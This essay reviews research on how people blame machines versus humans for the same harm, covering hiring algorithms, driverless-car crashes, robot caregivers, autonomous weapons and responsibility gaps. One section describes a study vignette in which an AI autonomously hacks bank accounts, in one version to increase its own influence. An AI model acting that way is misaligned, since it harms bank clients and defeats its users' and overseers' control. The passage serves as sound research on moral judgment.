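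All this supports the idea that people judge humans by their motives, but it is less clear that they ignore motives when they judge machines. Bigman and colleagues tested this by varying who wrote the algorithm. In every version, an algorithm or a human specialist penalised job applications that contained the word "women's". Some participants learned that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, and others that it came from a company that was founded and run by women and paid men and women equally.

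| Source of the discrimination | Perceived prejudice (1 to 7) | Outrage (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from a sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, makers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from an egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The outcome for women was the same in all four versions. If people judged machines only by outcomes, the three algorithms should have provoked equal outrage. Instead, the sexist company's algorithm provoked about as much outrage as the human did, and considerably more than the egalitarian company's algorithm. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been angry at the sexist company itself and let this affect their view of the algorithm. Even so, something other than the harm affected their judgment of what the machine did.

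That something may not be perceived prejudice. In a further study, Bigman and colleagues described the algorithm either as a calculating tool or as something like a person, with tastes and opinions of its own. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage was 52 in both cases. They infer that the humanlike description also reduced outrage in some other way, which they did not identify, and that this cancelled out the increase caused by perceived prejudice. But seeing more prejudice in a machine may do little to make people angrier.

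People may not always see less prejudice in algorithms than in humans. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had discriminated in the same way. The paper is a short conference abstract and does not explain the conflicting results, but Bigman worked on both projects, so a rival team's scepticism is not the reason.

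### Harm, or a standard the machine did not meet

The results about accidents can also be read another way. In both versions of one story, a falling tree made a vehicle swerve and a pedestrian was seriously injured, yet people rated the driverless car's action as more harmful. The outcome was the same, so it cannot explain the difference. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see an accident as a misfortune when a person is involved and as an error when a machine is. An error falls short of a standard, so people who rate the machine's action as more harmful may be judging that it should have done better.

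Their story about a tsunami helps separate the two readings. A politician or an algorithm is responsible for a coastal town of 10,000 people and has two options. One is certain to save half the town. The other is to try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. The algorithm's choice is a machine decision, since nothing breaks. Participants read one of three endings.

- When the attempt to save everyone failed and many people died, participants judged the algorithm much more harshly than the politician.
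- When the attempt succeeded, they thought better of the politician than of the algorithm.
- When the politician or algorithm chose to save half the town, they judged the two about equally.

If people simply gave more weight to harm when they judged machines, they should have judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician for saving only half the town, and given it at least as much credit for saving everyone. The pattern makes more sense if people expect a machine to succeed at whatever it attempts. They would then give it little praise for success, and Hidalgo told City Journal that people tend to take improvements by machines for granted. They may also treat a decision that turns out badly as a malfunction. Hidalgo and colleagues propose that people may see the failed algorithm as "a defective system that erred because of its limited capacities".

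The success ending fits the original account too, because people saw more intention in the politician's successful rescue and may have given credit for it. But another of the book's experiments shows that the standards people apply can also differ when the harm is the same. A runaway mine train will kill four miners unless a repairman, or a repair robot, diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Malle and colleagues had reported in 2015 that people blamed humans for diverting the train and robots for not diverting it. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 711 people and found no clear sign of this pattern. Whether they read that the repairman diverted the train or that he did not, 31% of people thought his choice was morally wrong. For the robot, 21% condemned diverting the train and 27% condemned not diverting it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

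The result for the human repairman changed when the single miner was his father. In that case, 39% thought it wrong to divert the train and only 20% thought it wrong not to. When the single miner was the person who had built the robot, judgments of the robot's two options did not differ significantly. The number of deaths was the same as before, but people apparently think a son owes his father something that a robot does not owe its builder.

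Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people's blame of both humans and machines depended on whether a norm had been broken. This agrees with the path model of blame, in which observers first notice that an event has violated a norm. If the model is correct, people may judge both humans and machines by whether they did what they should have done, but expect different things of each. That would contradict Hidalgo and colleagues' view that people have one moral philosophy for humans and another for machines.

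If people judge machines by standards and not by the harm, the difference between a decision and a malfunction could matter a lot to them. A malfunction always violates at least the makers' own standard. A car that follows a rule to protect its passengers may meet that standard and still break a norm that everyone else holds. People might be angry in both cases, but repairing the car would resolve only their complaint about the malfunction.

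An experiment could test these readings by keeping the injury the same and changing how well the machine performed. Suppose two driverless cars each hit a pedestrian at the same speed, one because no vehicle could have stopped in time and the other because it braked later than its makers had promised. People should judge the two cars equally if only the harm matters, but judge the second more harshly if standards matter. Hidalgo and colleagues did not tell participants how well a driverless car ought to cope with a falling tree, so participants had to supply their own standard, and some may have assumed that a good enough car would have missed the pedestrian.

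## The view that the choice belongs to the people who built the machine

Only a car's makers can promise that it will brake in time, so people who are angry that it braked later than promised may really be angry with the makers. The same could be true when a car chooses a path that hits a pedestrian. On this view, people who condemn a machine's decision are holding its makers responsible for a choice the makers had already made.

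1. A machine has no intentions of its own that anyone could blame.
2. When a working machine selects a harmful action, it applies a ranking of its options that people settled beforehand, with time to think.
3. The selection is therefore those people's considered act, and they have to defend it as one.
4. Nobody intends a part to fail, so a failed part shows at most that somebody was careless.
5. People blame considered acts more than carelessness, so they blame the makers more for a machine decision than for a malfunction.

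The fifth step agrees with the path model of blame, provided that the makers cannot justify their ranking.

### A reflex and a rule

We might excuse a driver who swerves into a pedestrian to avoid a truck, because he had perhaps a second to react and no time to weigh one life against another. An engineer who writes a rule for the same emergency months in advance can consult colleagues, run simulations and reconsider.

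The rule also applies to every car that runs the program. *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, 2018) contrasts the isolated reactions of human drivers with the patterns that code can produce across a whole fleet. If every car protects its occupants first, risk shifts consistently onto pedestrians. Liu cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's point that a car built to protect its occupants might do best to hit the lightest object in its way. That would put children in general at greater risk, which one selfish driver could not do.

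Makers also have a stake in the rule. In the trolley problem, the person who decides gains nothing either way. A carmaker sells to the people who ride in its cars, so it profits from a rule that favours them. People who suspect the company wrote the rule to sell cars will probably reject the company's reasons for it.

Liu nevertheless doubts that writing a crash rule amounts to targeting the person it kills. Targeting means acting intentionally against a victim identified in advance, whereas a crash forces a hurried choice that need not aim at anyone in particular. The circumstances of the crash also limit what the car can do, and the program only makes some outcomes more likely than others. Hurry is no defense for the makers, because only the car had to respond in an instant, but Liu's other points do count in their favor. Like Uber's engineers, the people who write a crash rule intend the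 rule but not the death. They accept that it may kill someone, without knowing whom, much as officials who raise a speed limit accept some extra deaths.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks. A company that fits a cheaper brake may know roughly how often it will fail, and it has as much time to think as the people who write a crash rule. A brake failure may therefore result from a risk the company calculated and accepted, and jurors can be very angry about such risks. The argument clearly separates decisions from malfunctions only when the makers did not knowingly accept the risk of failure.

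### Why the machine cannot take the blame

*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) defends the first step. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie could give to charity or betray a friend without feeling empathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in the tasks they take over from people, and argues that neither can be a moral agent.

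A moral agent has to respond to reasons and answer to others for its actions. Véliz holds that both require sentience, meaning at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Something that has never felt pain cannot understand what it means to inflict it. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy groceries, the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, which is only following an instruction. Its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. When a car follows a written crash rule, people chose the values on the list and their weights.

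Véliz's more important, practical worry is that if people blame algorithms, those who designed, commissioned and supervised them may escape blame and have less reason to be careful. Locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, because the robot does not value its freedom. Véliz thinks we should seek redress from the people behind an algorithm, and courts likewise do not let jurors blame the AI itself. However, the experiments on perceived agency give Véliz's worry only weak support. Dawtry and Callan found that people who blamed a robot more did not blame the humans around it less.

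The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues instead that a military robot that dealt well with people would have to interpret moral criticism and respond to it properly, so blaming it might have some point. Véliz would reply that the robot responds only to stand-ins for moral reasons. For example, a programmer might tell it never to make people cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception, but new situations would keep arising. This example suits a program made of written rules, but a modern language model can recognise that a child needs a vaccination without anyone adding an exception. Véliz's case against treating such a model as a moral agent therefore has to rest mainly on sentience.

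Véliz also writes that we do not feel moral outrage against algorithms. The hiring experiments by Bigman and colleagues make this hard to accept as a description of how people feel, although some of the outrage they measured may have been anger at the algorithm's makers.

The makers may be responsible for what a machine does even if it is an agent of some kind. Nyholm regards an automated car as an agent, but one that always defers to people who can stop or modify it. To show why this leaves people responsible, he imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery is the adult's idea, and the adult supervises, but the child holds the gun and does most of the work. We would hold the adult responsible, although the child is also an agent.

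With a car, it can be hard to say who corresponds to the adult. Nyholm suggests asking who can stop the car, whose preferences about driving style it follows, who can best observe its behaviour and who broadly understands how it works. He leaves the final division of responsibility open, but notes that the passenger sets the goal while the company determines how the car pursues it. A passenger who asks to go to the supermarket has not chosen whom the car should hit on the way, and if anyone did, it was the company.

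### When nobody can make amends

The philosopher Linda Eggert asks what changes morally when an algorithm determines whether to harm someone, and whom. On the usual view, violating a person's rights involves breaching a duty, and an algorithm has no duties in the ordinary sense. Yet Eggert holds that the victim had a right not to be harmed, and so was not merely unlucky, like someone struck by lightning.

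Eggert suggests that the wrong may lie in handing over the decision. An algorithm cannot recognise a moral consideration as moral, and it cannot want to get the decision right. We would not appoint psychopaths as judges, and Eggert argues that for the same reason we owe it to one another not to entrust moral decisions to such a system. This would give people a complaint against those who built or deployed the machine even if it ranked the options well. But Eggert warns that people who trace every harm to a human may underestimate how independently these systems act, and so supports only part of the argument from advance planning.

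If autonomous vehicles greatly reduced road deaths, but nobody was morally responsible for those that remained, the victims' families could still receive money, because someone who caused a harm or benefited from it can have a duty to compensate. But the families would have no wrongdoer to punish, and nobody would owe them amends for wrongdoing. Eggert thinks putting wrongs right has value in itself, so losing the chance to do so is a reason against letting machines make harmful decisions.

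It is not always a decisive reason. Eggert calls it "fetishistic" to prefer a world with more harm just so that somebody can make amends for it, and gives priority to preventing the harm. But even if autonomous vehicles reduced deaths overall, they would also change who dies. They would save people whom drunk or tired drivers would have killed, and would kill some people who would otherwise have lived. The families of the people they killed might find little comfort in the lower total.

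### When nobody wrote the ranking

The argument from advance planning works best when somebody wrote down how the machine should rank its options, which nobody does for a trained system. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the usual way of assigning responsibility fails for such systems.

Traditionally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. If someone burns down a house while using a candle properly, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This seems to reverse the view that makers are most to blame for machines that work as built. Matthias justifies the traditional rule by arguing that an operating manual transfers control to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. An owner who has never heard of a crash rule has not received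 control over it, so by Matthias's principle the responsibility should stay with the maker.

A machine that learns while in use breaks this arrangement, because no manual can specify what it will do. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that remembers which kinds of terrain were hard to cross, and one day drives into a hole. The operator gave no such command. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and that the rover acted on experience it had gained on Mars. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so an error need not be a flaw in the product. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems fairly answerable because a machine selected the act.

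*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the attack was not a mistake. The machine had reasons, such as not having to guard prisoners, but they do not justify the attack. The programmers may have warned the buyers of this danger, and they could not predict what the machine would choose after learning from experience. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery, but did not control which target the machine chose. The machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer.

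Sparrow compares the robot to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control fully but is too young to be held responsible for killing. A just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, so Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that the argument relies on an incoherent picture of the weapon. The picture is awkward because the weapon has to be enough of an agent to make the choice instead of its makers, but not enough of one to be responsible for it.

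The comparison with child soldiers could also support the opposite conclusion. An adult who gives a child a gun cannot escape blame by pointing out that children are hard to control. Nyholm similarly argues that someone who uses a device running on a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous and unpredictable, is responsible for the harm it does. Wood (2024) argues that one or more humans will almost always be responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon and for everything that follows. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that someone could agree in advance to answer for an unpredictable machine in return for the prestige of high office.

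This reply makes a convincing case that the makers are responsible, but for releasing the system rather than for choosing the harm. A company that releases a trained car accepts a risk that the car will select a bad path, just as it accepts a risk that the brakes will fail. In both cases we would ask what the company should have foreseen and prevented. Releasing the system is therefore a reason to blame the makers, but not a reason to blame them more for a decision than for a malfunction. The original argument still has some force if the developers chose what the training rewarded. If they gave more weight to an injured passenger than to an injured pedestrian, they ranked the outcomes, even though they never specified which way to steer.

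When we cannot tell whether a trained system malfunctioned, the harm it caused is also harder to judge. Eggert imagines an autonomous weapon that kills civilians and destroys a nearby arms factory. If it malfunctioned and hit the factory only by accident, killing the civilians was wrong. If it aimed at the factory and calculated that the deaths were a proportionate side effect, they might have been justified.

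### Choices that people might be right to hand over

While Matthias and Sparrow treat responsibility gaps as a problem, Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should welcome some of them. Danaher calls a choice tragic when moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. A doctor who can save only one of two patients will feel that she has failed the other. Danaher also includes dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups.

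People can deny that such a choice is tragic, make it themselves and live with the guilt, or ask someone else to make it. The last option usually just moves the burden to another person. Facebook's content moderators, for instance, look at traumatic material so that others do not have to. A machine feels no guilt, so it could make the choice without anyone bearing that burden. But this works only if we do not then hold the people who used the machine responsible. Danaher would therefore leave the responsibility gap open in these cases, and suggests that social insurance could compensate people for serious unexpected harm. He limits the proposal to tragic choices and to systems we have good reason to trust.

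The best objection comes from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. Danaher illustrates it with hospital managers who must divide a budget among treatments for different illnesses. They would be responsible for the result if they divided it themselves, so they should be just as responsible if they let a machine do it. Danaher replies that people can be right to delegate a choice without being responsible for how it turns out. For example, two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field are not responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. The comparison is not very persuasive, because an arbitrator can defend the line, while Danaher himself holds that a machine cannot be responsible for its decision.

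Danaher also replies that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice. This is more plausible, but if it is true, the managers would not deserve blame even if they divided the budget themselves. The machine might help people accept this, but it would not be the reason the managers were blameless.

Programming a machine can make a tragic choice harder to avoid, because someone may have to state exactly how much each consideration counts. Danaher accepts this but points out that designers can build systems that do not reveal how they weigh considerations. A carmaker, for example, could choose not to know whose safety its cars prioritise. Companies could abuse this, and Danaher discusses a warning by Rubel and colleagues about "agency laundering", in which people obscure their responsibility by handing decisions to a machine. Their example is Facebook, which cited the complexity of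 its advertising system after the system facilitated antisemitic advertisements. Danaher wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice, partly to prevent such abuse.

### Where people put the blame

Experiments suggest that people consider who programmed the machine when they assign blame. McManus and Rutchick, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*, asked people about the buyer of an autonomous vehicle in a crash that was bound to kill either him or other people. Participants blamed the buyer less when the car was in full control, unless he had programmed it himself. This exception fits the argument from advance planning, since a buyer who programs the car makes his choice before the journey begins.

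In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024), McManus, Mesick and Rutchick extended the research to robot soldiers and to other people who might be at fault. They compared harms by human drivers and soldiers with identical harms by autonomous vehicles and robot soldiers. People blamed a driver more than someone who used an autonomous vehicle, and a soldier who did the harm more than one who had left the job to a robot. The less the user was involved in or knew about the programming that led to the harm, the more people blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives.

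The researchers measured blame in two ways and got the same pattern. In some measures, participants rated how much each party was to blame, and in others they divided a fixed total among the parties. With a fixed total, less blame for the user automatically means more for somebody else. The separate ratings are better evidence because participants could have blamed the user less without blaming the company more.

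People also hold users partly responsible. A study of accidents involving fully automated vehicles, *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, found that people in China and South Korea held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than ordinary taxi passengers. They expected the occupants to foresee what might happen if they used such a car, though they did not think the occupants had more control over the driving. Perhaps people see getting into a driverless car as a small choice to accept its risks, and releasing one as a much larger choice to do so.

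None of this shows that the makers deserve the blame they get. Participants may have reasoned that the company chose what the machine would do, or they may have wanted someone to blame and no longer had good reason to blame the user. An executive who approved a crash rule after rejecting a safer one deserves far more blame than one who never heard of the rule, and people who blame "the executives" may not know which kind they mean. It is also unclear whether participants shifted blame from the user to the company because the machine had made a decision. A driver usually has no part in designing the brakes either, so people might blame the manufacturer just as readily when the brakes fail.

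## Whether a choice makes the same harm seem worse

People might blame a carmaker just as readily for failed brakes as for a car's harmful decision, so we can't tell from their blame for the decision alone how much the decision added. To measure that, we take how much people blame a machine that selected a harmful act and subtract how much they blame one that did the same harm by malfunctioning. Then we do the same for a person.

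Machine difference = blame when the machine decided − blame when it malfunctioned

Person difference = blame when the person decided − blame when the person's body failed

The person difference is the difference between how bad a harm seems when a driver swerves into a pedestrian to save his own car and how bad it seems when a driver hits a pedestrian during a seizure. The harm has to be the same in every case.

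The three views lead to different predictions about the machine difference. If people blame machines because they see machines as making choices, the machine difference should be above zero and approach the person difference as the machine seems more like an agent. If people judge machines by the harm, the machine difference should be close to zero while the person difference is large. If people are really holding the makers responsible for a choice, they should blame the makers more after a decision than after a malfunction, unless the makers knowingly accepted the risk that the part would fail.

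The machine difference could even be negative, because in the path model of blame a well-justified decision can attract less blame than careless maintenance.

### Comparisons that come close

There seems to be no published experiment in which a human and a machine each cause the same injury, once by deciding and once by malfunctioning. Dawtry and Callan, for example, deliberately left out what caused the accidents they described. Other researchers have measured parts of what such an experiment would measure, or something similar.

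People blame a person far more for causing harm on purpose than for causing the same harm by accident. In *Moral contamination*, people read about someone who knocked a child to the ground and broke the child's arm. Average blame was 6.64 if the person did it on purpose and 0.88 if it was an accident, a gap of about five standard deviations. A seizure would presumably draw even less blame than an accident, since a clumsy person might have been more careful.

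Many experiments compare humans with machines, but most measure only which gets more blame overall, and the results vary. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people put less blame on the automated member of a driving team when both drivers made an error, and another in which people put more blame on automated drivers in every situation tested. *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* took real encounters in which an AI had done something wrong and rewrote them with human culprits. People judged the humans more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy. These results don't show how much a choice matters when a machine causes the harm, because people could blame machines more than humans in every case and still care just as much whether the harm was a choice.

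*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) comes closer to testing this, because it varied whether an agent broke a norm as well as whether the agent was a human or a machine. In its three studies, with 628 participants, a human and a machine each contributed independently to a harm on the road, in medicine or in war. In the first two studies, breaking a norm raised blame by a similar amount for humans and machines. If a decision is judged worse than a malfunction only because it breaks a norm, this suggests that the difference in blame between decisions and malfunctions is similar for humans and machines. But an agent that follows the norms has not malfunctioned, so the studies did not compare decisions with malfunctions.

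The most relevant work on machines alone is Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In its three experiments, an AI killed someone, slightly injured someone or harmed a company. Each time, people blamed the AI more when they perceived the harm as intentional, which suggests that perceived intention affects how people judge harm by machines. In two of the experiments, this link was explained by how much experience people perceived in the AI, and not, as expected, by how much agency they perceived. Dawtry and Callan's participants had rated the experience of robots near the bottom of the scale, so the findings conflict on which part of a machine's apparent mind matters.

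### An AI that hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that choosing an act raises blame. About 160 people in the UK and the US each read one of three versions of a story in which a widely used AI hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. The versions differ in how this happened.

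In one version, a user named Henry Brown instructs the AI to make money by infiltrating the accounts. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses to hack the accounts. In the version with the most autonomous AI, Brown only mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank for that reason. Participants rated the AI and the user separately, from 0 to 100, on blame and causal responsibility.

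| What the AI selected | Blame of the AI | Blame of the user | AI as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the user specified the hack) | 47 | 87 | 62 | 82 |
| The means | 74 | 50 | 80 | 51 |
| The goal and the means | 73 | 49 | 78 | 48 |

People blamed the AI 27 points more when it chose the means, and blame rose no further when it also chose the goal. They apparently cared whether the hack was the AI's idea, but not whether the money was for Brown or for the AI. The bank's losses were the same in all three versions, so a person who judged machines only by the harm would have blamed the AI equally in each.

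However, the AI did not malfunction in any of the versions. When Brown ordered the hack, the AI carried it out successfully. Only that version described Brown as "a malicious user", which gave participants an obvious culprit and may have made the AI look better by comparison. In the version where the AI chose the means, participants read that it "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", so they did not have to infer a choice from its behaviour.

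Some participants may have read that version as a malfunction rather than a decision, and blamed the AI heavily anyway. The AI's makers presumably did not build it to rob banks, and a later version of the story describes the same behaviour as a "failure" that better testing could have anticipated.

### The same crime with the roles reversed

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles and tested 160 other people. In this version, an AI tells Brown either to infiltrate the accounts or just to "generate money quickly", and Brown does the hacking. This lets us compare how much extra blame a human and an AI each get for choosing the means.

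| Who did the hacking | Blame when following an instruction to hack | Blame when selecting the hack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 47.5 | 73.8 | 26.3 |
| Human | 87.1 | 93.9 | 6.8 |

The difference for the AI is 19.5 points larger than the difference for the human. Based on the paper's standard deviations, that gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Taken at face value, the result means that choice matters more when people judge machines than when they judge other people, the opposite of what Hidalgo and colleagues found.

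We should not take it at face value. Blame of the human started at 87 out of 100, so it had little room to rise. More importantly, a person who obeys an order to rob a bank has decided to obey it, so the human row compares two decisions. Moving the money by accident, perhaps by typing the wrong account number, would have been closer to a malfunction, and people would surely have blamed Brown much less for that.

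The AI's row may be closer to the comparison we want. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to depart from its instructions. If so, the obedient AI resembles a broken one in that neither had a choice, and 26 points is a rough estimate of the difference between machine decisions and malfunctions. But people rated the obedient AI's blame at 47, which is high for something they think had no choice. They might blame a broken AI less, which would make the true difference larger, or they might blame it more because it also failed at its job.

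A further study added a developer to the story, which in effect tested whether people who blame a machine are really blaming its makers. When Brown ordered the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and had released it anyway to beat competitors. When the AI selected the hack, the developer had failed to test it properly. If people had been blaming the AI only because nobody had mentioned its makers, adding the developer should have reduced that blame. But average blame of the AI hardly changed, at 49 when it obeyed and 68 when it selected the means. In the version where the user had asked only for money, blame of him fell from 50 to 36.

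This counts against the idea that the machine is merely a stand-in for the company. People also did not judge the developer significantly more harshly when the AI selected the hack than when the user ordered it, although they should have if they treated the AI's selection as the developer's own. But the developer's conduct also differed between the two versions, and ignoring a known danger may seem worse than failing to look for one, which could have hidden an increase in blame.

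### When the choice is about whom to kill

A car that selects its victim may provoke more anger than one that kills indiscriminately. In *Deliberately prejudiced self-driving vehicles elicit the most outrage*, De Freitas and Cikara (2021) found that people were more outraged by the selective car. This was true even when the selective car killed someone from a less favoured group, such as the elderly, and the indiscriminate car killed someone from a more favoured group, such as a child.

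By people's own preferences, the child's death is the worse outcome, yet it made them less angry. This is hard to explain if people judge machines by outcomes. But a car that kills indiscriminately has not necessarily malfunctioned, since it may have been built to take no account of who is in front of it. People may also have been reacting to prejudice against the elderly rather than to selection itself.

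Research on how people want cars to behave supports this second reading. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, millions of people chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable accident, and they tended to spare the young, women and people of high status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that participants could not choose to treat people equally. They gave 1,129 people in the UK and the US similar forced choices, and gave another 1,223 people the extra option of treating both groups equally. In the first sample, 87.7% would save women over men, while 97.9% of the second sample chose to treat them equally.

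In one clear exception, Bigman and Gray found that people still wanted cars to save a larger group over a smaller one. In another study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, to one that also considered age, gender and status. People do not seem to object to every choice a car makes between victims. They may be angry at a car that selects an old person as the victim but accept one that selects the smaller group, in which case the difference in how they judge the harm would depend on what the machine selected and why.

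The Moral Machine researchers replied that the wording had favored equal treatment. Two of the options said that the car should kill one group to save another, while the equal-treatment option did not mention killing. They pointed out that this option could just as accurately have read "the self-driving car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a version that mentioned killing. Equal treatment remained popular, with 92.6% preferring that cars ignore gender, but its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

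The reply also presented new data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had adjusted sliders to show how much each consideration should matter. Users could choose equality by placing a slider in the middle, and they did so most often for gender, fitness and social status. They still clearly favoured the young over the old and larger groups over smaller ones. Each slider started at an estimate of the user's earlier preference, which may have pulled the answers toward the original results, but the pattern was similar among users who had moved the relevant slider.

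The two teams therefore agree that most people do not want a car to weigh gender or status, but they disagree about age. If many people think a car should favour a child, it is puzzling that De Freitas and Cikara found greater anger at a car that selects an elderly victim, unless people dislike seeing the preference put into practice. The two teams' data cannot resolve this because neither team asked people to assign blame after a death.

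### A robot that attacks and a robot that fails to help

*Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Küster, 2020) compared intentional with accidental harm by a robot. In the first experiment, 125 people read about an elderly man who trips while walking with a robot caregiver. The robot either attacks him or fails to support him. On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), the attack averaged 2.42 and the failure to help 4.38.

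An attack is worse for the man than a fall that nobody prevents, so the gap of nearly two points is not strong evidence that intention matters in judgments of machines. People also saw hardly any more intention in the attack than in the failure to help. They rated the attack 2.86 and the failure to help 2.40 on a scale from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional), a difference small enough to be chance. Many apparently thought that a robot must have malfunctioned if it attacked its patient.

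Pictures changed this impression in the second experiment, in which 112 people saw an image of a robot attacking the man with a club, reaching out to him or not responding. Perceived intention was 5.89 for the attack, well above the midpoint. People who only read about a violent robot may therefore assume that it malfunctioned, so an experimenter who wants them to judge a decision has to check that they believe the robot made one.

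For the third experiment, Swiderska and Küster showed 129 people an animation in which either a robot or a human kicked the man or ran to help him. People rated the kick as much more wrong than the help (1.61 against 4.89, where lower means more wrong), and overall they judged the robot about as they judged the human. Like the experiment we need, this one had two kinds of agent and two kinds of act, but it compared deliberate harm with help. Even someone who cared only about outcomes would think a kick worse than help.

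In the first and third experiments, people also attributed less agency to the attacker than to the agent that failed to help or tried to help. We might have expected the reverse if people condemn a machine because they see it as an agent. However, the agency score included understanding other people and knowing right from wrong, and anyone who attacks an old man will score badly on those items. Observers could therefore give the robot a lower score and still think it able to choose.

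### When intention makes the damage look larger

Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, showed that people see the same harm as greater when someone intended it. *Intent to Harm*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one of the stories they used, in which a chief executive makes a bad investment that costs employees part of their pay. Some participants read that he did it intentionally, to make the employees work harder for profits in future, and others read that it was a mistake. Those who thought he had meant it considered the pay cut more damaging. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, 80 people took part.

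The effect also appeared when people only had to add up numbers. Participants read about a town with a water shortage and saw a rapid series of costs, such as lost crops and medical supplies. *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a blog post about the research, reports that the costs came to $2,862. People who thought a lack of rain had dried up the river estimated $2,753 on average, while people who thought a man had diverted it estimated $5,120. Paying participants for accuracy did not remove the error. Neither did giving them a separate space for punitive damages, where they could have expressed their anger without changing the total.

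The water shortage comparison is quite similar to comparing a malfunction with a decision, because nobody is to blame for a lack of rain. In the studies where the same person caused the harm either way, the wish to blame that person accounted for the whole effect. Ames and Fiske think that people who want to blame someone exaggerate the harm as part of building a case against that person.

Legal training does not seem to prevent this. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared how judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated accidental and intentional harms of equivalent severity. All three groups rated the intentional harms as more severe. The judges and attorneys rated the accidental harms as less severe than the untrained group did but rated the intentional harms about the same, so the gap between their ratings was wider.

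If machine decisions also make the same harm seem worse, that complicates the view that people judge machines by the harm. Hidalgo and colleagues' model relies on participants' own ratings of harm, so if resentment of a car's choice led people to rate the injury as more serious, the effect of that resentment would appear in the model as a response to harm.

The evidence on whether people exaggerate harm by machines is mixed, and it compares machines with people, not decisions with malfunctions. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2021) found in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* that 933 trial judges treated injuries from a self-driving vehicle as more serious than injuries from a human-driven one. Swiderska and Küster's participants, however, thought the elderly man would suffer slightly less with a robot than with a human (5.68 against 6.09). Those averages include the animations in which the robot or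 human tried to help, so they are weak evidence about attacks in particular.

### The experiment that would settle it

The experiment that would settle this question needs four groups of participants, all reading about the same crash. A truck pulls out, and a car swerves onto the pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The person in the car is unhurt.

| | Decision | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The program selects the pavement over braking in its lane | The steering motor fails and turns the wheels toward the pavement |
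| Human | The driver selects the pavement over braking in his lane | The driver has a first seizure and his arm turns the wheel |

Failed steering is better than failed brakes because the car can follow the same path in all four versions. The stories should also state that nobody had reason to expect the fault or the seizure. Otherwise, participants might blame a careless mechanic in one version and have nobody comparable to blame in another.

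Participants would rate how much they blame the car or driver and, for the driverless car, the company that made it. They should also say whether they think the car malfunctioned, since Swiderska and Küster's first experiment suggests that some will see a malfunction where the researcher meant to describe a choice. Finally, they should estimate the pedestrian's medical costs from a list, as in the study of the water shortage, to show whether the decision made the same broken leg seem worse.

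The experiment would have to be large. The result we want is a difference between two differences, and each of the four averages adds its own random error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group (n) has to be about

n = 4σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the smallest difference between the differences that we want to detect. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. On a seven-point scale, a standard deviation of 1.5 is realistic. A δ of 0.3 is about as much as the word "robot" added to blame in Dawtry and Callan's studies. With these values,

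n = 4 × 2.25 × 7.84 / 0.09 = 784

or 3,136 people altogether. Detecting a 0.3-point gap between just two groups would take 392 people in each, or a quarter of the total.

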